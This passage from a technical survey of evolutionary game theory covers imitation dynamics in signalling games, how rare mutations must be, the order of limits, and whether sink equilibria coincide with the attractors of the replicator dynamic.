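Signalling games have even more idle plans, because a receiver's plan covers signals that nobody sends. Veller and Hayward study a small version of a game by Crawford and Sobel. The state of the world is 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3. A sender sees the state and sends one of three costless signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses a number r from 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The payoffs are

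- −(r − θ − γ)² for the sender,
- −(r − θ)² for the receiver,

where θ is the state. The receiver wants r to match the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by γ, the misalignment of their interests. The sender has 27 strategies and the receiver 125, so there are 3,375 pure profiles.

At an equilibrium where the sender always sends the same signal, the receiver learns nothing and chooses 1. Such equilibria exist for every γ, and more informative ones exist only if γ is small. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people will settle on the most informative equilibrium available, because it is better for both and stands out. Veller and Hayward test this with populations of 100, a selection strength of 1 and rare mutations:

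| Signals | Equilibria exist for γ | Most common in the long run for γ |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each state | Up to 0.5 | Below about 0.4 |
| One for state 0, another for states 1 and 2 | Up to 0.75 | From about 0.4 to 1 |
| No useful information | At any value | Above about 1 |

The results broadly support Crawford and Sobel, but the most common outcome changes at different values of γ than the set of equilibria does. For γ between 0.4 and 0.5, fully informative equilibria exist but are not the most common outcome. One likely reason is that deviating from them lowers a player's payoff very little. At γ = 0.45, a sender who reports state 0 as state 1 loses only 0.033 on average. In a population of 100, such a mutant is still about an eighth as likely to take over as a neutral one.

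When γ is between 0.75 and 1, the most common way of signalling does not belong to any equilibrium. Ties may explain this. Suppose γ = 0.8, and the receiver answers the signal sent in state 0 with 0 and the signal sent in states 1 and 2 with 1.5. In state 0 the sender would like 0.8, which is slightly closer to 1.5 than to 0, so senders drift or switch to sending the second signal in every state. The receiver then answers it with 1. The other signals are now unused, so the receiver's answer to one of them can drift to 1.5. Senders gain by using that signal in states 1 and 2, but in state 0 they prefer the answer 1. The receiver can again tell state 0 from the others, and the cycle can start over.

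### Beer and quiche

Veller and Hayward's other signalling example is Cho and Kreps's beer–quiche game. Player 1 is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast but not the type, and decides whether to fight. Player 1 gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast (beer if surly, quiche if a wimp) and 2 more for avoiding a fight. Player 2 gets 1 for fighting a wimp or for leaving a surly player alone.

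In one equilibrium both types drink beer, and in the other both eat quiche. In each, player 2 would fight anyone who had the other breakfast. Cho and Kreps reject the quiche equilibrium with their Intuitive Criterion. A wimp who eats quiche and avoids a fight already gets the best possible payoff and could only lose by drinking beer. Player 2 should therefore infer that a beer drinker is surly, and so should not fight him. But then a surly player would rather drink beer than eat quiche.

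The preference graph leads to the same choice by another route. While everyone eats quiche, player 2's response to beer is idle and can drift from fighting to not fighting. Surly players then gain by drinking beer, and no path leads back to the quiche equilibrium. The beer equilibrium also has a tie leading out of it, but this one starts a cycle:

1. Both types drink beer, and player 2 would fight a quiche eater. Player 2's response to quiche drifts to not fighting.
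2. Wimps switch to quiche, which raises player 1's expected payoff from 2.9 to 3.
3. Player 2 can now recognise wimps and starts to fight quiche eaters, which raises player 2's payoff from 0.9 to 1.
4. Wimps go back to beer, which raises player 1's payoff from 2.8 to 2.9.

These four of the 16 profiles form the only sink equilibrium. In Veller and Hayward's calculations, with a selection strength of 0.2, they are also the most common profiles in the long run, while the quiche equilibrium is rare at every population size. Imitation thus selects the same equilibrium as the Intuitive Criterion, although the players need not know each other's payoffs. But the populations also spend time at three profiles that are not equilibria.

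Their weights depend on population size. With more than about 20 members in each population, the beer equilibrium is the most common profile. In smaller populations, the most common is the profile where wimps eat quiche and player 2 fights them, even though wimps would do better to drink beer. The gains and losses along the cycle are only 0.1, so selection has little effect in small populations. In a population of 10, a mutant who earns 0.1 less than the others is about 91% as likely to take over as a neutral one, compared with 8% in a population of 200. Under very strong selection, even these small differences decide which mutants take over, and only the step between tied strategies remains slow. The profile with the tie, which here is the beer equilibrium, then has 94% of the weight with populations of 50, as in the modified matching pennies game.

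## How rare mutations must be, and the order of limits

The chain on pure profiles assumes that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. No positive mutation rate guarantees this. How small the rate must be for a good approximation depends on how long a population stays mixed after a mutation, which can range from a few hundred steps to trillions.

### Bounds for a single population

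Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, work out how rare mutations must be in a single population with two strategies. At each step one member revises its strategy. With probability μ it switches to the other strategy, and otherwise it compares payoffs with another member and may copy that member's strategy under the Fermi rule. They compare the exact long-run distribution with the one from the small chain and measure the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

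How rare mutations must be depends on whether the game has a stable mixture, which exists if each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. A mutation rate below the order of 1/(m ln m) is sufficient if there is no stable mixture, but the rate must be below the order of e^(−m)/√m if there is one.

| | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(m ln m) | 0.017 | 0.0022 |
| e^(−m)/√m | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

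These are orders of magnitude, and one shouldn't use them as they stand, because the theorem multiplies them by the acceptable error and by a constant that depends on the payoffs. For example, with tied strategies and μ = 0.0022, a population of 100 is mixed most of the time.

Suppose that after a mutation a population stays mixed for T steps on average. Mutations occur in a pure population at rate μ per step, so the population is mixed for a fraction of about μT of the time, as long as this fraction is small. To keep it at 1%, μ must be 0.01/T. The table gives T for three cases with α = 1. The third is the hawk–dove game, in which two hawks who meet get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0.

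| | T, m = 20 | T, m = 100 | μ for 1% mixed, m = 20 | μ for 1% mixed, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strategies tie | 142 | 1,035 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The mutant always earns 1 more | 181 | 1,353 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hawk–dove | 2,845 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the strategies tie, the formulas of Wu and colleagues give T = 2m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m−1)), which is of order m ln m. A steady advantage leads to a similar time. Wu and colleagues also cite Antal and Scheuring's result that in games without coexistence, even a mutant that succeeds takes only on the order of m ln m steps to take over.

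In hawk–dove, when a share x of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3x and a dove earns 1 − x. Hawks do better when x is below one half and doves do better when it is above, so selection pushes the population toward an even mixture. To become pure again, the population must drift against selection until one strategy disappears, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the population grows. With α = 1, T grows roughly as e^(m/4), so the bound e^(−m)/√m is much too strict for this game. The exponent is proportional to α, so stronger selection makes the mixture last longer.

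The two bounds hold for the Moran process and for any imitation rule that responds smoothly and positively to payoff differences. If selection weakens as the population grows, so that αm stays constant, 1/(m ln m) is the right order for the mutation rate in coexistence games too. For more than two strategies, Wu and colleagues only speculate that a mutation rate of this order suffices when no group of strategies has a stable mixture.

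A population can be close to pure most of the time even when mutations are still too frequent for the small chain to be accurate. For two tied strategies, *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* finds a critical mutation rate of 1/(m + 2), or about 0.01 for m = 100. The long-run distribution peaks at the pure states below this rate and at the even mixture above it.

### Hawks and doves in one population and in two

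In the limit of rare mutation, a single population playing hawk–dove alternates between having only hawks and having only doves, neither of which is an equilibrium. With α = 1, it has only hawks 88% of the time and only doves 12% of the time, whatever its size. The ratio of these weights is e^(2α) because nobody plays against themselves. Otherwise the weights would be equal. The limit is an excellent approximation for a population of 20 with a mutation rate of one in a billion. With 100 members and the same mutation rate, the approximation is useless because the population is mixed 99.96% of the time.

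When each role has its own population, such as owners and intruders in a dispute over territory, both profiles in which one role plays hawk and the other plays dove are strict equilibria, since either player would lose 1 by switching. They are the only sink equilibria, and with equal populations each has half the weight under strong selection. A player's payoff does not depend on how many others in the same population are hawks, so nothing keeps either population mixed. The same payoffs therefore lead to an even mixture in one large population and to a convention in two.

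The one-population version of α-Rank gives a third answer. Omidshafiei and colleagues present it as a special case of their multi-population model, but to make it fit, they assume that a member's payoff comes only from playing the member it is compared with. When a hawk is compared with a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0, however many hawks there are. With 50 members and α = 0.1, the population is all hawks 99.99% of the time, although everyone then earns −1. If payoffs came from the whole population, as in the model of Wu and colleagues, it would be all hawks 55% of the time.

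For chess and other zero-sum games, this shortcut does little harm. If one program beats another by M points on average, and each breaks even against itself, the better program is ahead by about M in every mixture of the two. In the head-to-head comparison it is ahead by 2M, which has the same effect as doubling α. In games that are not zero-sum, however, a strategy can rank highly by exploiting others because the ranking leaves out how badly it does against itself.

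### Bounds for several populations

With one population per role, a population can stay mixed for long only if its strategies tie, or if changes in another population keep reversing which strategy is better. Veller and Hayward give a rule of thumb for this setting. A mutant's fate takes up to about m generations to settle, and I populations of m members produce about Iμm new mutants per generation. A second mutant therefore appears in time with a probability of about Iμm². To keep this below a threshold ν, the mutation rate must satisfy

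μ < ν/(I · m²).

With two populations and a threshold of 5%, this is 6 × 10⁻⁵ for m = 20 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for m = 100. Veller and Hayward calculate that the human mutation rate at a single site, about 10⁻⁸ per generation, is low enough to meet the condition in populations of up to about 1,500.

The condition is harder to meet for people who learn. The mutation rate is then how often people experiment relative to how often they reconsider what they do. With 20 people in each role, the condition allows only one experiment per 16,000 revisions. Someone who reconsiders every day and tries something at random once a year experiments about 40 times too often. Veller and Hayward point out that a generation may be a very short time in a learning model, so experiments may be rare on that scale. But people would then have to look at their colleagues' payoffs many times a day.

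They suspect that one can loosen the bound to the order of 1/(m ln m) in most games, as with one population. Ties are a reason to keep the stricter bound. Most tied mutants die out quickly, but under the Fermi rule a tied mutant that takes over needs 2m(m − 1) steps on average, or 19,800 steps with 100 members. In the entry game, entering becomes profitable as soon as more than half of the incumbents would accommodate, so an entrant can succeed while the incumbents are still drifting. If μ is near 1/(m ln m), dozens of mutations occur during one takeover by a tied mutant. The small chain leaves out these overlaps, so it gives the wrong waiting times in games where play moves through ties.

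The other exception is cycling. In matching pennies, both populations can be mixed at once and keep reversing each other's advantage. Veller and Hayward expect that the bound must be as small as e^(−m)/(I√m) in this case, by analogy with coexistence in one population. This is probably too strict for pairwise comparison. Without mutation, large populations that copy under the Fermi rule circle around the half-and-half mixture without being pulled towards it, so chance should carry them to a pure profile much sooner than it carries a mix of hawks and doves to all hawks or all doves.

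### Letting the population grow first

So far the population size has stayed fixed while the mutation rate went to zero. The wait for the next mutation then eventually becomes longer than any mixture can last, so the population is nearly always pure. If instead the mutation rate stays fixed while the population grows, the mixture of hawks and doves lasts longer and longer, but a pure population still waits only about 1/μ steps for a mutant. In the limit, the population is always near the even mixture, and this remains true when the mutation rate then goes to zero.

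The two orders therefore give different predictions for the same game and the same copying rule. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, shows what each order selects when a single population has two strategies. Let x be the share that plays strategy 1. For the Fermi rule, his result uses the function

J(x) = α · ∫₀ˣ (π₁(y) − π₀(y)) dy,

where π₁(y) and π₀(y) are the two strategies' payoffs when a share y plays strategy 1. The function rises wherever strategy 1 does better and falls wherever it does worse.

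- If the mutation rate goes to zero first, only the two pure states can keep weight. Strategy 1 survives if J(1) is positive and strategy 0 if J(1) is negative.
- If the population grows first, the states where J is largest survive, and these are Nash equilibria.

In a coordination game, J first falls and then rises, so it is largest at one of the two ends, and both orders of limits select the same equilibrium. For hawks and doves, J(x) = α(x − x²), which is zero at both ends and largest at one half.

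The two orders of limits disagree more sharply if two hawks who meet get −1.2 each instead of −1. The mixed equilibrium then has 45% hawks, and the population settles there if its size goes to infinity before the mutation rate goes to zero. But J(1) is now −0.1α, so if mutation vanishes first, a large population consists only of doves almost all the time. With α = 1 and 100 members, it has no hawks 99.96% of the time, even though a single hawk would earn twice as much as everyone else. Hawks often invade, but the population usually returns to all doves when it next becomes pure. With 20 members, it is pure hawk slightly more often than pure dove.

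Fudenberg and Imhof extend the analysis with mutation vanishing first to any number of strategies. For each pair of strategies they work out how fast the fixation probability changes as the population grows:

- If the mutant strategy is always better, the probability does not vanish.
- If it ties, the probability is of order 1/m.
- If it is always worse, or if each strategy is the best reply to itself, the probability vanishes exponentially.
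- If the strategies can coexist, it vanishes exponentially when the mutant strategy is worse on average over all mixtures, and otherwise it does not vanish.

The exponential rates then serve as resistances, and the tree with the smallest total resistance usually determines which strategy survives. Where several strategies tie, as the conditional cooperators do in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the factors of 1/m determine which one survives. Fudenberg and Imhof warn that if the population limit is taken before the mutation limit, the long-run distribution may not be concentrated on pure states.

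The order of limits also matters with several populations. In matching pennies, if mutation vanishes first, the outcome is the sink equilibrium, in which play moves through all four pure profiles. If the populations grow first, even a little mutation pulls their circular paths inwards, and both end up half heads and half tails. This is the mixed Nash equilibrium, which the populations almost never visit when mutation vanishes first. In two-population hawk–dove, however, both orders lead to the two asymmetric equilibria.

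The right order depends on the application. Sandholm reports Binmore and Samuelson's argument that in economic settings people experiment and make mistakes too often for mutation to vanish first, so taking the large-population limit first usually fits better. Genetic mutations may be rare enough to take the small-mutation limit first. One can also take both limits together, as Hart does for backward induction. But he requires μm to stay above a positive constant, which is incompatible with the small chain because that needs μm ln m to go to zero.

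The copying rule also matters in large populations. Over any fixed period, a large enough population closely follows a differential equation. Sandholm compares two rules. Under the first, people switch when dissatisfied with their own payoff, and under the second, they copy others according to how well those others are doing. For the versions he studies, both rules lead to the replicator dynamic. In the long run, however, in certain simple coordination games, the first rule selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff and the second selects the safe one.

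### Committed agents

The two orders give different results because a population of imitators can lose a strategy and can then recover it only through a mutation. Sandholm prevents this by adding committed agents, who always play the same strategy. Each strategy has at least one, so there is always someone to copy. He argues that this is realistic when a decision matters little to some people, or when they are too busy to reconsider it.

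With committed agents the process is irreducible even without mutation, and J alone determines what survives. A state x has a long-run probability of roughly

e^(m · (J(x) − max J)),

whether mutation vanishes first, the population grows first, or there is no mutation at all. For hawks and doves with the original payoffs this is e^(−αm(x − 1/2)²). With α = 1 and 100 ordinary members, the number of hawks among them is between 43 and 57 about 70% of the time. The ordinary members are all doves for a share of time on the order of 10⁻¹², compared with 12% in the limit of rare mutation without committed agents. One stubborn hawk and one stubborn dove are enough to change the prediction completely.

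If the number of committed agents stays fixed as the population grows, their choice of strategies does not affect which state survives. If they remain a fixed proportion of the population, the outcome shifts towards their mix of strategies. When they are numerous and nearly all play one strategy, almost all the other agents end up playing it too.

Sandholm proves this for two strategies, where an exact formula for the stationary distribution exists. He conjectures that the order of limits is also irrelevant with three or more strategies. The difficult case is when the number of committed agents is fixed and mutation vanishes first. Near a pure state of a large population, almost nothing changes from one step to the next, and the standard methods for bounding the probability of escape do not apply. The theorem also assumes a single population, so it does not show how committed agents would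 affect sink equilibria in games with one population per role.

### Methods for mutation that is not so rare

For a single population of moderate size, one can often compute the stationary distribution directly, without taking a limit. *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2013) comes with software for this. Its results are exact for processes that, in the long run, move equally often in both directions between any two states, and approximate for others. With several populations, there are soon too many joint states to compute the distribution this way in practice.

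Another option is to keep the small chain but add the mixed states in which the population spends a long time. For hawks and doves, a third state for the even mixture is enough. The chain then moves from a pure state to the mixture when a mutant succeeds, and back when chance eliminates one of the strategies. With 100 members, α = 1 and a mutation rate of one in a billion, the mixture correctly receives 99.96% of the weight. Adding more mixed states gives successively better approximations, still with far fewer states than the full process. This method works even when strategies coexist stably, but it requires first finding out which mixtures last.

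As mutation becomes rare, the total share of time spent in mixed states goes to zero, but the relative shares of those states do not. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) examines a distribution that Allen and McAvoy introduced, which describes where the population is when it is not pure. The paper proves that the limiting probability of each mixed state is proportional to the time the population spends there between the appearance of a mutant and its takeover or extinction.

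In theoretical biology, *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) uses the same threshold as Wu and colleagues. If mutation is much rarer than 1/(K ln K), where K sets the size of the population, only one mutant type is present at a time with high probability. One chapter considers somewhat more frequent mutation, so that several mutant types compete to invade the residents. It restricts the possible traits to a finite directed graph and describes step by step which types become resident, including cases where several coexist. This description has to track the growing mutant populations as well as the residents.

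Some learning rules need no mutation, because people who follow them can return to a strategy that nobody uses, so no state traps them. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) compares two such rules, introspection and aspiration, with the Moran process and imitation under the Fermi rule. Under introspection, people compare their payoff with what another strategy would earn them, and under aspiration, they compare it with a target.

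Introspection can also lead to sink equilibria without the limit of rare mutation. If each role has a single player, introspection with the Fermi probability is the same as binary log-linear learning, and the state is always a pure profile. Under strong selection, play is again a random walk along the arrows of the preference graph, though ties have a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/m.

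## Whether sink equilibria match the attractors of continuous imitation

If populations grow large before mutations become rare, their behavior closely follows a differential equation over any fixed period. A solution concept for imitation would be more robust if it also described that equation's long-run behavior.

### From copying to the replicator dynamic

Suppose two members of a large population meet, and one earns Δ more than the other. Under the Fermi rule, the probability of copying the better strategy exceeds that of copying the worse one by tanh(αΔ/2), which is close to αΔ/2 when selection is weak. If a share xₛ of the population plays strategy s, this share therefore changes at the average rate

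ẋₛ = xₛ · Σᵣ xᵣ · tanh(α(πₛ − πᵣ)/2) ≈ (α/2) · xₛ · (πₛ − π̄),

where πₛ is the payoff to s and π̄ is the population's average payoff. Apart from the constant α/2, which only sets the speed, the right-hand side is the replicator dynamic. If selection is strong and three or more strategies are present, the two equations can differ. While one population is switching between two strategies and the others are monomorphic, both move in the same direction for every α. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that their imitation model has this limit on the edges of the space of mixed profiles.

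A strategy that nobody plays stays absent under the replicator dynamic, so every pure profile is a rest point. A rest point is an attractor if populations return to it after a small disturbance, as they do at a strict Nash equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium is never an attractor. After a change of variables, the replicator dynamic preserves the volume of any region of mixed profiles, so the region cannot shrink onto an equilibrium in its interior. By the same argument, every attractor reaches the boundary, where some strategies are absent.

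### Chain components

In matching pennies, the replicator dynamic moves in closed loops around the mixed equilibrium. No loop attracts nearby paths, so the only attractor is the set of all mixed profiles. Because many games have more complicated paths, some of them chaotic, Omidshafiei and colleagues use Conley's looser notion of a cycle.

They explain chain recurrence with a story in which Alice simulates the dynamic on a computer that makes a small rounding error from time to time, and Bob secretly chooses the errors. A point is chain recurrent if Bob can always bring the simulation back to it, however small the errors must be and however long he must wait between them. Two chain recurrent points belong to the same chain component if he can take the simulation from either one to the other. A sink chain component is one from which he cannot take the simulation to another component.

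In matching pennies, arbitrarily small perturbations can move play from loop to loop, so all mixed profiles form one chain component. Of the five chain components in a 2×2 coordination game, only the two strict equilibria are sinks.

Bob's errors act like rare mutations. At a pure profile, an error can introduce a tiny share of an absent strategy. If that strategy earns more than the current one, the dynamic raises its share almost to 100%, and another small error completes the change. If the two strategies earn the same, Bob can move the population from one to the other with many small errors. He can therefore follow any path of arrows in the preference graph, so all the profiles of a sink equilibrium belong to one chain component.

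In 2019 Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that every asymptotically stable sink chain component of the replicator dynamic contains at least one Markov–Conley chain. A set is asymptotically stable if paths that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The theorem left open whether any such component exists. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that sink chain components always exist and that every sink chain component, asymptotically stable or not, contains a sink equilibrium.

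Every attractor contains a sink equilibrium too. An attractor must reach the boundary, so some of its points leave at least one strategy unused. The volume argument applies again to the replicator dynamic of the game without that strategy, and repeating this leads to a pure profile in the attractor. All the arrows out of such a profile must lead to profiles in the attractor, because otherwise a tiny disturbance would let the populations escape. The attractor's pure profiles are therefore closed under weakly better replies, and every nonempty set closed in this way contains a sink equilibrium. Attractors do not overlap, so a game has at most as many attractors as sink equilibria.

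### The conjecture

Biggar and Shames conjectured that sink equilibria and sink chain components match one-to-one. They also made the stronger conjecture that the sink chain components are exactly the contents of the sink equilibria. The content of a sink equilibrium is the set of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to pure profiles in the sink. In Shapley's game, for example, the content is a loop of six edges, along which one player mixes two strategies while the other plays a pure one.

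If sink equilibria had matched the attractors of continuous imitation, the attractors would have been easy to compute and independent of the sizes of payoffs. Biggar and Shames proved half of this claim, that the chain component containing a sink also contains the sink's whole content. The other half, that the component contains nothing else, still had to be proved.

If a sink equilibrium is a product set, its content is exactly an attractor. This follows from Ritzberger and Weibull's earlier result on closed product sets. It settles whether sink equilibria match attractors for every game whose sinks are single profiles, including potential games without ties.

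Two-player zero-sum games are harder because their sinks need not be product sets. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the content of the game's only sink is the only attractor, and that it attracts every starting point where all strategies are present. They give a 3×3 example in which eight of the nine profiles form the sink. Raising one payoff from 3 to 4 changes which strategies the players use in equilibrium but reverses no arrow, so the attractor stays the same.

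An attractor can be much larger than the region where most paths end up. In the 2×3 game where player 2 always earns 1 more from M than from R, the sink contains all six profiles, so the attractor is the whole space of mixed profiles. Yet the ratio of R-players to M-players shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, so R dies out whenever M is present at the start. But if M starts out absent or extremely rare, R can first spread through most of the population. The definition of an attractor accounts for such starting points, and they are the usual case for imitators with rare mutations, because most strategies are absent most of the time.

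### A source inside a sink

Biggar and Papadimitriou showed in 2025 that both conjectures are false. Their counterexamples rely on local sources. A pure profile in a sink is a local source if there is a subgame, not wholly contained in the sink, in which every player would gain by switching alone from that profile to any other available strategy. (A mixed profile can also be a local source, if every strategy it leaves unused in the subgame would earn more.)

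Changing one cell of Shapley's game is enough to create one. Let both players earn 1.5 instead of 0 at (A, A):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The sink equilibrium now contains (A, A) as well as the six profiles of the cycle. At (C, A), player 1 can raise their payoff from 1 to 1.5 by switching to A, which leads to (A, A). Either player can then raise their payoff to 2 by switching to B, which leads back to the cycle. (B, B) and (C, C) remain outside the sink equilibrium.

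Consider the subgame with only A and B. In the preference graph, one player moves from (A, A) to B, and the other then prefers to stay at A. In large populations, both sides can start to move at once. If B has the same share b in both populations, it changes at the rate

ḃ = b(1 − b)(1 − 3b)/2.

From a tiny share, b grows toward 1/3. At b = 1/3, the profile (B, B), which is not in the sink, has probability 1/9. Any attractor that contains (A, A) must also contain the mixed profile at b = 1/3, so the content of the sink is not an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the same is true of every sink with a local source.

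The path in this example is very narrow. If B is slightly more common in one population than in the other, the first population ends up playing only B and the second only A, as in the two-population version of hawk–dove. Both resulting profiles lie in the sink. The stronger conjecture still fails, because an attractor must attract every path that starts close enough to it.

### Two sinks but only one attractor

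The weaker conjecture could still have been true if each sink had its own, somewhat larger attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou's first counterexample to it is a three-player game in which the players have three, three and two strategies.

The important part is a subgame in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. At (0, 0, 0), each player gains by switching to 1. But once one of them has switched, everyone earns 1 and nobody wants to move, so no path of arrows leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Now suppose that 1 has the same share w in all three populations. Then

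ẇ = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)²,

which is never negative. The share rises from near zero towards one half, where every player is indifferent. A tiny push past that point is enough for it to continue towards one.

Because of the game's other strategies, (0, 0, 0) is in one sink equilibrium and (1, 1, 1) is in another. Any attractor that contains the sink with (0, 0, 0) must therefore also contain the sink with (1, 1, 1). Every attractor contains a sink, so every attractor contains the sink with (1, 1, 1). Since attractors do not overlap, the game has two sinks but only one attractor.

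This construction cannot work with two players. If every move away from one profile and every move towards another raises the mover's payoff, player 1 can switch first and player 2 second, so a path of arrows always connects the two profiles. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead join several narrow paths. The route starts at a local source in one sink and leads to a mixed rest point of a 2×2 subgame. There, player 2 is indifferent between two strategies, but a third strategy earns more, and a path leads to a rest point that uses it. After several such steps, the route reaches a pure profile outside the first sink, and from there the second sink.

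The preference graph does not show that the route exists, because whether the third strategy earns more at each rest point depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Each player's order of preference is therefore not enough to determine whether large populations can get from one sink to another.

### Other learning rules

Abbadi and colleagues study a large family of learning rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned, then chooses the mixture of strategies with the highest total after subtracting a penalty. The penalty typically discourages putting too much weight on a few strategies. One particular penalty gives the replicator dynamic.

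They prove that for all these rules, the pure profiles in any stable set are closed under strictly better replies. If a stable set contained a pure profile from which one player could gain by leaving the set, then from some starting points the other players would stay close to that profile for a long time. The deviating player's total for the better strategy would keep growing until the player switched and play left the neighbourhood of the set. If a set attracts all nearby paths of the replicator dynamic, including those on the boundary, its pure profiles are also closed under equally good replies.

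Conversely, if no arrow leaves a product set, its content is asymptotically stable under every rule in the family. In a game without ties, the two properties are therefore equivalent for product sets.

For other sets, the converse fails even in a game with three players who have two strategies each. Apart from the whole game, the only closed set contains seven of the eight profiles. When player 3 sticks to one strategy and the other two mix about evenly, player 3 gains on average by switching, although switching can lead to four profiles, one of which is outside the set. Player 3 starts to switch before the others have moved away from their mixture, and play leaves the set. This happens under every rule in the family, from starting points where all strategies are present, so the failure is not limited to the replicator dynamic or to disturbances that leave some strategies out.

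In this game no pure profile is a local source, but the even mixture is one. It is still unknown whether every sink whose content is not an attractor contains a local source.

### Payoff conditions for a match

To rule out escapes, we can ask how the probability of a profile outside the sink changes when play is close to the sink's content. For any two pure profiles h and q, add up what each player would gain at h by switching alone to that player's part of q:

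Φ(h, q) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(qᵢ, h₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(h)],

where uᵢ is the payoff to player i and h₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies in h. Under the replicator dynamic, the probability z(q) that randomly drawn players produce the profile q changes at the rate

ż(q) = z(q) · Σₕ z(h) · Φ(h, q).

Near the content, almost all the weight in this sum is on profiles h in the sink. If Φ(h, q) is negative for every such h, the outside profile q becomes less likely.

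Abbadi and colleagues call a set resilient to aggregate deviations if Φ(h, q) is at most zero for every h in the set and every q outside it. They prove that if no arrow leaves a resilient set, its content is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic, for any number of players. If these sums are all strictly negative, the result extends to other learning rules in the family. The condition is easy to check from the payoff table.

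The condition holds for the six-profile cycle in the original version of Shapley's game. At (B, C), for example, player 1 would gain 1 by switching to A and player 2 would lose 1 by switching to A, so the sum is zero. The condition fails in the modified version because each player gains 0.5 by switching to B at (A, A), which makes the sum for (B, B) equal to 1.

For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a less demanding condition, called pseudoconvexity. It concerns only 2×2 subgames with exactly three profiles in the sink. In each such subgame, let q be the profile outside the sink and h the profile that differs from q in both strategies. The sink is pseudoconvex if Φ(h, q) is at most zero in all of these subgames. Its content is then an attractor of the replicator dynamic.

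Matching pennies with a safe option C, where (C, C) gives each player a payoff of 1, meets this condition. Its sink contains every profile except (C, C). At each heads-or-tails profile, the loser would gain 1 by switching to C and the winner would lose 3, so the two changes sum to −2. The content of these eight profiles is therefore an attractor.

Pseudoconvexity also explains why the conjecture holds for zero-sum games. In such a game, Φ(h, q) = −Φ(q, h), since one player's gain is the other's loss. If q lies outside the sink and both its neighbours in the subgame lie inside it, each player gains by moving from q into the sink, so Φ(q, h) is positive and Φ(h, q) is negative, as the condition requires.

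Resilience and pseudoconvexity are both sufficient conditions, but neither is necessary. Abbadi and colleagues describe a closed product set in which one player would gain 5 and the other would lose 3 by deviating towards an outside profile. The set is not resilient because these changes have a positive sum, yet its content is asymptotically stable. The set is pseudoconvex, because no 2×2 subgame can have exactly three profiles in a product set. However, the proof that pseudoconvexity is sufficient covers only two players. If a sink is not pseudoconvex, finding a local source would show that its content is not an attractor, but without one the question remains open.

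### Cycles with one exit per profile

For one important class of sinks, the preference graph is enough to identify an attractor. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) proves that if a sink equilibrium is a cycle in which each profile has exactly one arrow leading out, its content is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. This holds for any number of players and any payoffs that produce these arrows. The result covers Shapley's game and Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, which has a cycle of six profiles. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game needed special assumptions about the payoffs.

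Pseudoconvexity alone is not enough to prove this result. It holds for a cycle in a two-player game if every step brings the same gain, as in Shapley's game with the payoffs used here, but it can fail if the gains differ.

The proof tracks the total of each strategy's past payoffs. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' shares changes at a rate equal to their payoff difference. A population therefore switches when another strategy's total catches up with the leading strategy's. Near the cycle, almost everyone in each population plays the same strategy most of the time, so one can calculate how long play stays at each profile.

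In Shapley's game, one player switches at the end of each stay. Over the previous three stays, from oldest to newest, the strategy that this player will adopt fell behind the leading one by 1, 1 and 2 per unit of time. It now catches up by 1 per unit of time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth stay, then

Tₙ = 2Tₙ₋₁ + Tₙ₋₂ + Tₙ₋₃.

The populations move ever closer to the pure profiles, and in the long run each stay near one is about 2.55 times as long as the one before.

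Biggar and Papadimitriou express one lap around a cycle as a matrix that acts on the totals. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than one and some further conditions hold, paths that start near the cycle keep following it. They prove that a repeating sequence of profiles is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under the best-response dynamic, a continuous version of fictitious play. A computer can check whether a given sequence is stable in polynomial time. A stable sequence need not be an attractor, since it may attract only starting points where all strategies are present.

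By contrast, a sink that is a cycle of four profiles involves only two players with two strategies each, so it is a product set. Its content is an attractor, but it includes all mixtures of these strategies. As in matching pennies, the stays near each profile do not grow longer, and paths inside the content circle the mixed equilibrium instead of approaching the edges.

### What this means for finite populations

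The counterexamples do not affect the theorem on rare mutation and strong selection, because the escapes described above occur only when at least two populations are mixed at once.

The modified version of Shapley's game shows the difference. With strong selection, the random walk behind α-Rank spends 1/11 of the time at (A, A) and the rest at the six profiles of the cycle, so it is never at (B, B) or (C, C). But when a B-mutant in player 1's population starts to spread at (A, A), player 2's population also gains by switching to B until a third of player 1's population plays B. If mutations are frequent enough for a B-mutant to appear in player 2's population before then, B can spread in both populations and some players will meet at (B, B), a possibility the sink equilibrium leaves out.

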